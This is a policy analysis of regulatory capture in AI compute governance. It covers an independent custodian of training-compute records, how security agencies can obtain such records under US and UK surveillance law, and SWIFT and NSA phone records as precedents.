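Information management matters most to a custodian because a custodian needs facts but doesn't set the policy agenda. In one example from the interviews, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, leaving out details such as the amount of training compute. Interviewees hardly mentioned information overload, the closest match to Wagner's theory, possibly because few AI rules existed for companies to comment on.

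The experts were describing the situation in early 2024, when nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Most did not think that American policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by convenience and approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a list, which may have prompted some of the answers.

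In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. They drew up the list of mechanisms from earlier research and ten months of weekly expert meetings, then refined it while applying it to the articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

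These counts depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The counts also depend on who labels the articles. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

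Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. The study counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it succeeds, so 249 is the number of reported attempts, ties and arguments, not of captured decisions. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study is mostly evidence that companies sought influence.

### Why a custodian still needs developers

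Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. For instance, Heim and colleagues' 2024 description of a typical training run assumed a fairly constant load. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, part of the job looks like serving customers, because the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A developer's engineer could explain this to a regulator in an hour, and a regulator who asks for such help has not been captured.

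*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. The study used language models to find the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 US federal agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

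This is only partly reassuring, because Tran and colleagues left out appended reports and mass campaigns of near-identical letters, which could account for much of the bulk that agencies have to handle. Counting citations also cannot reveal information that a company withholds. Tran and colleagues report that earlier research is mixed on whether comments change rules. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

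The comparison with compute records is also loose. If a company misleads an agency in a public comment, a university or a rival can write in to correct it. But a developer's explanation to a custodian would usually be confidential, so the custodian's own staff might be the only people able to question it.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would avoid the problem by writing fewer technical rules. He expects large technology companies to shape any law aimed specifically at their products, so he prefers general law, such as liability for causing harm. A reporting threshold measured in operations is the kind of rule he distrusts. But people who sue after an accident need to prove who trained the model and when. Without compute records, the developer would hold most of that evidence.

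### Measuring compute independently

A custodian could depend less on developers if the chips produced trustworthy readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several ways to build this into AI hardware, based on an August 2024 workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers. Secure meters and tamper-resistant parts could report the compute used without revealing the developer's code or data. Encrypted links between chips could help prove which chips had worked together. In the example of the 32,000 chips, a secure meter could settle whether utilisation was 40% or 45%.

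O'Gara and colleagues also describe the obstacles. The parts would have to withstand physical attacks by skilled and well-funded opponents, possibly including governments, and the readings must not reveal trade secrets. Developers use many chip designs and network layouts, so one type of meter may not suit them all. New hardware takes years to design and produce, and in the meantime the custodian would have to rely on less secure readings from older chips. The custodian would also have to trust the chip maker. Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and the developers are among its most important customers.

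Someone also needs the power to make developers accept the meters. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use, each under four arrangements: national regulation, international agreement, industry self-regulation and rules set by online platforms. It rates only three of the 80 combinations as blocked, all under industry self-regulation. The ratings don't cover training runs, but a meter that measures training would face a similar difficulty if developers could choose whether to install it.

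Even a perfect meter would count operations without recording their purpose. Suppose it showed that the 32,000 chips had run at 43% utilisation, for a total of 1.07 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer might reply that 8% of these went on side experiments unrelated to the finished model, which would bring the run down to 9.84 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under the threshold. To check this, the custodian would have to go through the developer's own logs.

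## Influence from security agencies through legal orders, secrecy and policy direction

A security agency can often order a custodian to hand over records rather than having to persuade it, and can usually keep the order secret. The agency may also have a say in the custodian's rules, and changing those rules can make over-disclosure a routine requirement.

### Orders to hand over records

The simplest American order is a subpoena, a written demand for documents or testimony. Prosecutors can issue one through a grand jury, and many federal agencies can issue their own, without asking a judge first. The recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can subpoena a cloud company for a customer's name, address, login times, IP addresses and means of payment, which make up most of the identity data in a compute record. They generally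 need a court order for other usage records and a warrant for the content of messages.

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI can send to communications companies, financial institutions and credit bureaus in terrorism and counterintelligence cases without a judge's approval. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that a letter to a communications company covers only a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. A subpoena can obtain more, but the FBI can bar the recipient of a national security letter from telling anyone about it.

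Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) works on a much larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure, which Congress created in 2008. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that explains how agencies will choose foreign targets abroad and handle and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives to "electronic communication service providers", and no judge approves the individual targets. Agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The national security blog emptywheel points out that the government can use a directive to demand technical help as well as messages.

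| Order | Who approves it | What it could obtain | Can the recipient talk about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency | Identity and payment data from a cloud company | Often, unless a court forbids it |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | A few facts about a communications customer | Usually not |
| Section 702 directive | Two senior officials, under a court's yearly approval | Foreign targets' communications, and technical help | No |

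Section 702 covers communications, so it is a poor tool for obtaining a custodian's table of chip-hours. An agency could still use it to read a foreign developer's emails to its cloud company, or perhaps the data the developer sends to rented chips.

Moving records from a cloud company to an independent custodian would change which of these laws apply. The Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a legal order, and customers can sue a company that does so improperly. The act was not written for a body that only holds records about cloud customers. National security letters probably wouldn't reach an independent custodian, but nothing in the act would stop it from handing over records voluntarily, so the law that created the custodian would have to prohibit that.

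### Who has to obey Section 702

In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider because the government had lost a court case. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the surveillance court ruled that one company's service met neither part of the definition that the government relied on, and the government lost its appeal. The appeal court applied the definition to each service separately, so a company could be a provider for its email service but not for something else it sells. The court kept the type of company secret, but the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, cites a *New York Times* report that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

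The 2024 law added any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or store communications. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. ZwillGen had warned that similar wording in an earlier bill would cover data centres, companies that rent out space for servers, and business landlords.

The Senate Intelligence Committee defended the change in the Congressional Record (2024) as a technical modification to fill a critical intelligence gap. The Brennan Center replied that even if the problem was narrow, the wording was deliberately broad, because the administration did not want to reveal which type of provider it had in mind. The Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for that type of provider, though a later administration could drop the promise. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but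 remains classified* describes a proposed amendment that would have put the limit into law. But the amendment defined the limit by reference to a secret court opinion, so the public still would not have known which companies the clause covered.

Most data centres that rent out chips probably meet the wider definition, since their machines can store customers' messages. It is less clear whether an independent custodian would. If it only received a monthly spreadsheet from each provider, it would have no access to anyone's equipment. If it ran its own meters inside data centres to reduce its dependence on developers, it might count as a service provider with access to equipment that carries communications. An agency could then order it to help collect foreign customers' messages, a task unrelated to keeping compute records.

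The 2024 law also mentions a "custodian" in a clause about people who act for a provider. ZwillGen thought the term, as used in the earlier bill, could cover any third party that supplied a provider with equipment, storage or even cleaning. No court has publicly decided whether the term covers a body that holds compute records.

### After the law lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Congress extended it to April 30 (*Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, 2026) and then to June 12, when it lapsed. Collection has continued because the surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and existing directives stay in force until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, collection can continue through March 17, 2027.

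A company that refused a directive today would be in a weak position. The government could ask the court to order the company to comply, and the court could hold it in contempt if it still refused. The court decided in 2008 that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law remained binding after that law expired. Defense One (2026) reported in June that it was less settled whether agencies could add new targets under their existing certification.

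If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would probably be easier to show for a state-owned AI laboratory than for a private company.

Congress may well act first. Starks (2026), in *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill*, reports that 27 civil liberties groups oppose adding a renewal to the annual defence bill without a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports renewal, urged officials to finish before his party takes over both chambers, because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. Lawmakers had not agreed on a renewal by November 18. One Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider, so anyone designing a custodian now cannot know whether the 2024 wording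 will stay in force.

### How Britain does it

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives judges a more direct role in individual decisions. For the most intrusive powers, a minister issues a warrant and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. The act applies to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to include many cloud companies.

A 2024 amendment is more relevant to custodians. It requires an intelligence agency to get a warrant, again approved by a judge, before it uses access that the public lacks to examine a large set of personal data on an outside body's systems. Compute records are mostly about companies, but they also contain names, logins and payment details, so the amendment might apply to a custodian that let agency analysts search its files. If an American custodian voluntarily gave analysts the same access, a judge might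 never be involved.

In Britain, the Home Office can also serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means of giving access to data and forbids it to reveal the notice without a minister's permission. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one covering encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users but could not confirm that the notice existed. The Home Office then asked a tribunal to keep even the basic facts of Apple's legal challenge secret, and the tribunal refused.

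### What a board would not see

American recipients of FISA orders may not tell the affected users or the public about them, and can appeal only in secret, as *Reason* explained in 2013. Someone who receives a national security letter with a disclosure ban may tell a lawyer and the people needed to comply. Since 2015, the government has had to justify the ban to a judge if the recipient requests it.

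Suppose a custodian's head of records receives a secret order for one developer's file. The head of records and a lawyer find it valid and comply. A year later a broader order arrives, then a request to send some data automatically. The board sees no change in budget or staff. Board members without security clearances may not be allowed to read the orders, and engineers may see only a new export job with an uninformative name. Perhaps four people would know if the custodian had begun accepting requests without checking them.

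Reuters reported in 2016, citing former employees, that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. The chief executive and the top lawyer had reportedly agreed to it without telling the security team, who found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading, and the government did not publish the order. If the account is right, a team whose job was to detect intrusions noticed the program because it looked like one. A custodian's staff would be less likely to notice a copy of a billing table.

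Judges still review some of these requests, though they normally hear only from the government. The surveillance court received 1,856 requests in 2012 and rejected none, though the government withdrew one. Outsiders cannot tell from the approval rate how closely the court examined requests. The presiding judge said in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially after the court asked questions.

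Published counts are useful only if they measure the right thing. American law lets companies report the number of national security demands they receive only in ranges, such as 0 to 249, so a custodian with three orders could report the same range as one with 240. A single order might also cover one customer or every customer. The FBI's counts of searches for Americans' data collected under Section 702 are more informative. Searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These figures do not show whether each search was justified, but Congress can ask about the trend. For compute records, a useful figure would be the number of customers whose data left the custodian.

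### When companies resist

Technology companies sometimes resist these demands, as Alan Rozenshtein describes in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). He was working at the Department of Justice when he posted the article, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. He argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook have financial and ideological reasons to resist, because customers value privacy and many employees distrust surveillance. They insist on formal legal process where they might have helped informally, challenge orders in court, and campaign for changes in the law. This can bring in judges and legislators who might otherwise never have examined the practice. Apple used all three tactics in 2016, when it publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone.

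His account also suggests that a company has less reason to resist a government request if its customers will never find out, if it depends on the government for contracts or licences, or if its managers agree with the purpose of the request. Secrecy removes much of the financial reward for resistance. In the 2008 case, the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day for resisting the surveillance directives. Yahoo lost, and for about five years it could not tell customers that it had fought them.

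An independent custodian would have even less incentive than a phone maker to resist government orders. Developers and compute providers would be legally required to supply their data, so they could not leave in protest as a phone maker's customers can. The custodian's staff might care about privacy, but they might equally have come from intelligence work. The most practical substitute for these incentives is probably a duty to insist on procedure. The founding rules could require the custodian to demand a written order every time, hand over only what it covers, and ask a court to narrow any order that seems too broad, all of which can be done without publicity.

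Junior legal staff would do much of the work of answering legal orders. Little was known about how companies respond to warrants and subpoenas, so Fang (2024), in *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, interviewed companies' legal and compliance staff and law enforcement agents. A custodian's safeguards could fail among its junior staff, for example if one clerk had to answer 50 requests a week and the quickest way to answer each was to send the customer's whole file.

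A custodian can also protect data by not keeping it. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it provided only the account's creation time and the date of its last connection, because it stored nothing else. A compute-record custodian could not keep so little, since accident investigators may need records from years earlier. But it might keep the chip-hour records and delete IP addresses and card details once it had confirmed who the customer was.

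### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Security officials can also influence records by helping to write the rules that create them. Until recently, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exception.

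Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre may need one too if it starts serving such customers later. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across data centres that work as a unit. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the figures it handles. For an Nvidia H100 this comes to about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold works out as:

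12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

That is just over 1% of the 60,000 chips needed for the 90-day training run in Heim and colleagues' estimate. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a leading model.

It also gives companies strong reasons to keep compute records:

- Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must check their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries.
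- A data centre near the threshold has to know how much computing power its customers from those countries can use, and across which sites.
- Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running.
- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the chips are for companies based in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that this exemption depends on monthly reports.

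An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), required some licence applicants to name certain remote users. Export regulations generally require companies to keep such records for five years and produce them on request. The government can therefore obtain a good deal of information on foreign compute use without a custodian, and the agency that receives it has a security mission.

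### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the part of the White House that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

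The public also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip that step, though it is accepting comments for 60 days afterwards (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Secretary of Commerce can extend the licence requirement to more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the adviser could be the only official consulted outside the department.

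This shows that the body that formally issues a rule about compute may not decide its content, but it does not show that the bureau was captured. The bureau's stated purpose already includes national security, so a stricter rule on Chinese access does not obviously depart from it. It is also unclear whether the bureau's officials objected. A president can direct executive departments, and the White House often coordinates rules that affect several of them. The National Security Council is not an intelligence agency looking for data, and nobody has reported that either author received customer records it was not entitled to.

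The same procedure would be more worrying for an independent custodian with a narrower purpose. Suppose its rules allow it to release records only to investigate AI accidents. If security officials could rewrite those rules without public comment, they could add "and to protect national security", and the custodian could then send them a file every week without breaking its rules. An auditor who checked transfers against the rules would find no violations. To detect the change, the auditor would have to compare the rules with the purpose that the legislature originally approved.

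### The case for access, and when it becomes capture

Security agencies have good reasons to want compute records. A custodian can see that a trading company in Singapore rented 5,000 chips, but only an agency with other intelligence may know that a foreign military controls the company. Telling the customer about the inquiry would give the customer time to move the job or split it among several accounts. Agencies also need the records quickly. Defense One reports that the surveillance court typically has up to 30 days to rule when a company refuses a directive, which would be a third of a 90-day training run.

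Officials also point to the value of surveillance in general. Michigan Public (2026) reported a government figure that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The figure measures how often agencies use the information. It doesn't show how often they could have learned the same thing another way, and it isn't directly about chip-hours. Still, a custodian that refused every request would protect smugglers and hostile governments along with honest customers.

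Access becomes capture when the custodian stops deciding for itself what its rules allow and the change lasts. Suppose an agency asks for weekly totals on all foreign customers to avoid repeated orders, and the custodian agrees although its rules require an order each time. Three years later, the agency's analysts choose which data the custodian collects. Every request may have had a sensible reason, but the custodian now works partly for the agency. If the legislature had openly required the weekly totals, the custodian would only have been obeying the law. Customers would have lost the same privacy, but the remedy would have been to change the law rather than the custodian's management.

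A reviewer with clearance to read the orders could look for this drift by comparing the records the custodian handed over with those the orders named, and by checking whether the custodian still narrowed or challenged any requests. A year without refusals would not prove much, since the agency may have learned to write better requests. Repeated transfers of records that no order covered would be much stronger evidence, especially if the custodian's managers knew about them and did nothing.

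## SWIFT payment records and American phone records as precedents

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) is probably the closest example of a record custodian under pressure from security agencies. It holds sensitive data about other companies' customers, and from late 2001 it secretly gave some of that data to the US government. It also won controls that few custodians have had, including the right to station its own staff alongside the government's analysts. A later American plan would have created a private custodian for phone records, but the government dropped it before anyone could test it.

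### How SWIFT came to hand over payment records

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators. The messages name the payer and the payee. SWIFT kept a copy of each message for 124 days at two identical centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, and US authorities could subpoena the American copy.

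The *New York Times* exposed the programme in June 2006 in *Bank Data Sifted in Secret by U.S. to Block Terror*, which Forno (2006) copied to a mailing list. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Wall Street executive had reportedly told a senior official about SWIFT's database. Intelligence officials discussed having the CIA secretly access it, but Treasury officials preferred to approach SWIFT directly.

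The Treasury issued its own subpoenas. Elsea and Murphy (2006), in *Treasury’s Terrorist Finance Program’s Access to Information*, trace this power to a law on economic emergencies. They add that the main American law on bank privacy generally covers only institutions that take deposits. Treasury lawyers concluded that this privacy law did not protect SWIFT's records, because SWIFT was a messaging service. Privacy law could similarly fail to protect records held by an independent compute custodian.

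Investigators first asked for a small part of the data. SWIFT could not extract it and offered everything instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Defend Bank Data Tracking* (2006), which quotes the Treasury Secretary. By late 2006 SWIFT had complied with 64 subpoenas, which typically covered multiple countries and up to several weeks of messages. It copied the messages into a "black box" owned by the US government, where analysts searched them. The database was at a CIA site in Virginia.

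SWIFT had no tool for selecting records, so it disclosed more than investigators had first wanted, apparently without being bribed or threatened. A compute custodian could avoid this by building and testing such a tool before it receives its first order for records.

### The controls SWIFT negotiated

By 2003 SWIFT's executives were worried about legal liability and considered pulling out. The administration invited them to Washington, where they met Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI. The executives agreed to continue in return for tighter controls. Some CIA officials opposed the controls because they wanted unrestricted access, but the Treasury saw the controls as a necessary compromise.

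The controls let analysts search the data only as part of terrorism investigations, not to pursue tax fraud or drug trafficking. Before each search, an analyst had to type in a reason linking the target to such an investigation. The system recorded every search, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reviewed the records as an outside auditor. SWIFT also posted employees, known as scrutineers, to watch the searches as they happened.

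The scrutineers were potentially the strongest of these safeguards, but accounts of their power differ. Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said in *Statement of Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* that they could stop any search if they had concerns about its link to terrorism. The Los Angeles Times reported only that they could appeal to Treasury officials. Analysts had to satisfy SWIFT only if the scrutineers could stop a search; otherwise, the Treasury had the final say over its own programme.

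Levey told reporters that analysts had run at least tens of thousands of searches, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. A total of 100,000 over almost five years would be about 60 a day, few enough for a small team to read the reason for each. Levey also said that one person had lost access after an inappropriate search, although the Treasury and SWIFT knew of no abuses. This suggests that somebody was checking the searches, but Levey did not say who had caught the inappropriate one.

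The Article 29 Working Party noted that security rules stopped the scrutineers from reporting the details of their findings to colleagues at SWIFT. SWIFT's 25 directors had heard about the programme, but they would have struggled to learn of any problems with it from their own employees.

The central banks that oversee SWIFT and some members of Congress also knew about the programme but did little to check it. The central banks considered SWIFT's response to the subpoenas to be outside their competence, according to the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). At a July 2006 hearing, published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Terror Finance Tracking Program* (2007), Representative Barney Frank complained that officials had briefed 28 House members, 23 of them only in May 2006, when the administration knew that newspapers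 had the story. Levey replied that officials had followed the usual practice of telling the leaders of the intelligence committees.

### An auditor with other business

The ACLU and Privacy International, two civil liberties groups, challenged the choice of Booz Allen as auditor in *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006), a memo to the EU regulators. Booz Allen had $1.59 billion in federal information technology contracts, and its customers included the National Security Agency (NSA). It had also won 13 contracts, worth more than $23 million, for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism.

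The firm employed about 1,000 former military and intelligence officers, including James Woolsey, a former CIA director, and Mike McConnell, a former NSA director. Within six months of the memo, McConnell left to become Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating the agencies whose searches his old firm had audited. Several of the firm's executives had also publicly urged companies to share more information with the government.

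The memo bases its argument on Booz Allen's lopsided incentives and does not accuse the firm of hiding anything. If the SWIFT audit paid 5 million dollars a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.3% of the firm's federal technology contracts. An audit report that angered officials could therefore have cost the firm far more than the audit paid.

It is also unclear who hired the firm. The chairwoman of the July hearing spoke as if the Treasury had hired it, while the EU regulators listed the audit among SWIFT's own measures. Even if SWIFT chose and paid the auditor, the firm would still have depended on the government for other work.

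A firm like Booz Allen was a practical choice because the auditor needed staff with security clearances who could understand intelligence searches, and most such people had worked for the government. A compute custodian would also struggle to find qualified auditors without government ties. It could require an auditor to give up other security contracts for several years, but would then have to pay enough to make that worthwhile.

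Neither the Treasury nor SWIFT appears to have published Booz Allen's findings. Without them, the removal of one person and the statements that there were no known abuses are weak evidence of the audit's quality, because a poor auditor might also have reported few problems.

### What European authorities concluded

The Belgian Privacy Commission found in September 2006 that SWIFT had made considerable efforts to obtain guarantees but substantial errors of judgement. It thought SWIFT should have told European authorities about the subpoenas from the beginning, so that governments could negotiate a solution.

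Two months later the Article 29 Working Party concluded that SWIFT had broken European data protection law. Banks had collected the data to process payments, and SWIFT had let the Treasury use it for a different purpose without telling customers. The regulators also considered the bulk transfers disproportionate and held that a private audit and SWIFT's own reviewers could not replace an independent public authority.

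SWIFT objected in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* that the regulators had turned down its requests for a meeting. It also argued that Belgian privacy law and American counterterrorism law conflicted. SWIFT reported that the Belgian public prosecutor decided in December 2006 not to take legal action.

Later findings were more favourable. In June 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written commitments on how it would use, protect and delete the data. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the Belgian commission concluded in December 2008 that the company had complied with Belgian data protection law. Two months later the European Commission confirmed that the Treasury had respected its safeguards from the outset, relying on a review by Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge known for terrorism cases. His experience helped him understand the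 programme, but critics could question his independence for much the same reason they could question Booz Allen's.

These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The regulators in 2006 mainly asked whether SWIFT should have sent the data and whom it should have told, while Bruguière reviewed how the Treasury handled the data after receiving it. Analysts could have followed every search rule even if SWIFT should never have sent them so many records. But the Belgian commission changed its view of SWIFT's own conduct after two more years of investigation.

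In early 2010 SWIFT began keeping messages between European countries only in its European centres, where American subpoenas did not reach them, so the United States needed an agreement with the EU to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected an interim version in February 2010, and a revised agreement took effect that August. Moving the data gave European institutions bargaining power they had lacked when SWIFT negotiated in private.

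### Europol's role as a checker

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the Treasury has explained why it needs the data and made the request as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, SWIFT must comply. Europol never sees the messages, and inspectors reported that the agency did not know how much data SWIFT transferred, according to Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*.

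EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011) reports that, at the first inspection, four requests were so abstract that inspectors could not tell whether the Treasury had narrowed them. Treasury officials had also given Europol much of the information orally, which left nothing in writing to check later.

Europol then revised its procedures, and in 2015 its inspectors judged them sufficient. But the inspectors also reported that the transfers were still massive and regular (Europol Joint Supervisory Body, *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement*, 2015). They saw a clear tension between the duty to narrow each request and a programme that depends on bulk data.

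The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, later took over the inspections. EDPS (2019) examined six monthly requests and found that Europol managed its checks well overall. However, the Treasury based its requests partly on an annual analysis of which countries and types of message were most useful, and Europol had accepted the results without seeing the analysis. The requests were also long, and the Treasury did not mark what had changed since the previous month, a mild version of the information overload that Wagner described in American rule-making.

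The inspectors also found that nobody checked whether Europol and SWIFT had received the same request, so Europol could in theory have approved one document while SWIFT acted on another. A compute custodian could prevent this with little effort by refusing to act on an order until the reviewer confirmed that the custodian's copy exactly matched the one it had reviewed.

Europol also benefits from the transfers it approves. In 2014 it processed 904 leads that the Treasury had volunteered and another 4,414 in response to requests. Between 2019 and 2021 the programme produced more than 58,000 leads for European countries, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. The leads may well have helped to solve serious crimes, but because Europol uses them, it has more reason to approve large transfers than a data protection authority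 would have had.

The secrecy rules also limited supervision of Europol. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, asked to read an inspection report on Europol. She was bound to keep it confidential, and Europol was willing to show it to her. The United States blocked access, using a veto that the European Commission had accepted in a side arrangement the European Parliament had never approved.

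The agreement did improve one safeguard. It let the European Commission appoint a person in Washington, answerable to neither the Treasury nor SWIFT, who could review searches alongside SWIFT's staff and block them. European officials who reviewed the programme had less independent evidence. In one early review, they relied largely on interviews and written answers from the Treasury and did not check the search logs themselves.

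### How far SWIFT's safeguards would protect compute records

SWIFT resisted more than a fully captured custodian would have. It handed over too much data at first and did not tell its customers for almost five years. But it also threatened to leave, demanded the right to watch searches, narrowed the data it supplied and moved much of it out of reach.

The scrutineers and the search log probably did the most to prevent misuse of data the Treasury already had. They applied to individual searches, each of which began with a suspect. Compute records are harder to protect this way because they cover far fewer customers. An agency might want a monthly table of the 200 largest users, which would fit on a few pages. Once an analyst has read the table, a log of later searches offers little protection, so a reviewer would have to examine the table before it left the custodian.

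Limits on the purpose of searches would also be harder to enforce for compute records. Levey said that analysts could not search SWIFT's data for economic espionage, and the European Parliament had worried that the programme might allow it. An agency might ask about a foreign developer's computing power to assess a military threat, but the same figures would reveal the developer's commercial plans. A rule against commercial use would have to cover what the agency did with the figures afterwards.

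SWIFT's threat to leave gave it an advantage that a custodian created by law would not have. SWIFT also stored records for no more than 124 days, which reduced what a single order could obtain, whereas a compute custodian may have to keep records for years.

Finally, no custodian can guarantee that an agency will use the official route. In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had spied on SWIFT's network directly. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach. A compute custodian would need strong computer security as well as rules for handling orders.

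### The plan for a private custodian of phone records

Snowden, who had worked for Booz Allen, also revealed in June 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. The NSA kept them for five years. Its analysts were allowed to start only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and could then follow its contacts for three steps, or "hops". If everyone had 100 different contacts, the third hop would reach:

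100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 people

The NSA had already broken these rules. In 2009 it told the surveillance court that it had been comparing new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard. The court had renewed the programme for more than two years on the basis of inaccurate descriptions. The judges had depended on the NSA for their facts, so their approval was not the independent safeguard it appeared to be.

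In December 2013 a Review Group of five advisers appointed by President Obama recommended that the government stop storing the records. It proposed that phone companies or a private third party hold them, and that the NSA need a court order for access. The third party was mainly a fallback, to be considered if searching each company's records proved too inefficient and the programme was valuable enough to justify the trouble.

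| Holder | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Fast searches of a single database | The agency has to police itself |
| Phone companies | They already keep the records for billing | Searches are slower, and the government might press them to keep records longer |
| Private third party | A single database outside the government | It might work mainly for the NSA, and hackers would have one valuable target |

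In January 2014 Obama argued that a third party holding the phone records would perform "essentially a government function" with higher costs, more legal uncertainty and possibly less accountability. The following month the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for ideas on how the government could search the records without holding them.

Critics objected that a third party holding the phone records would become an extension of the NSA. The NSA would have been its main user, the government would presumably have paid for it, and its staff would have needed security clearances. It would have existed to make the NSA's searches possible. Even a nominally private company in that position could have little reason to refuse a request.

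But a private custodian might still have been an improvement. If its staff had been required to check every number before running a search, they might have noticed that most of the 17,835 numbers lacked approval. How much this helped would have depended on whether they could refuse to run a search and whether they could report problems directly to the court. The critics' prediction was reasonable, but it was never tested because nobody built the custodian.

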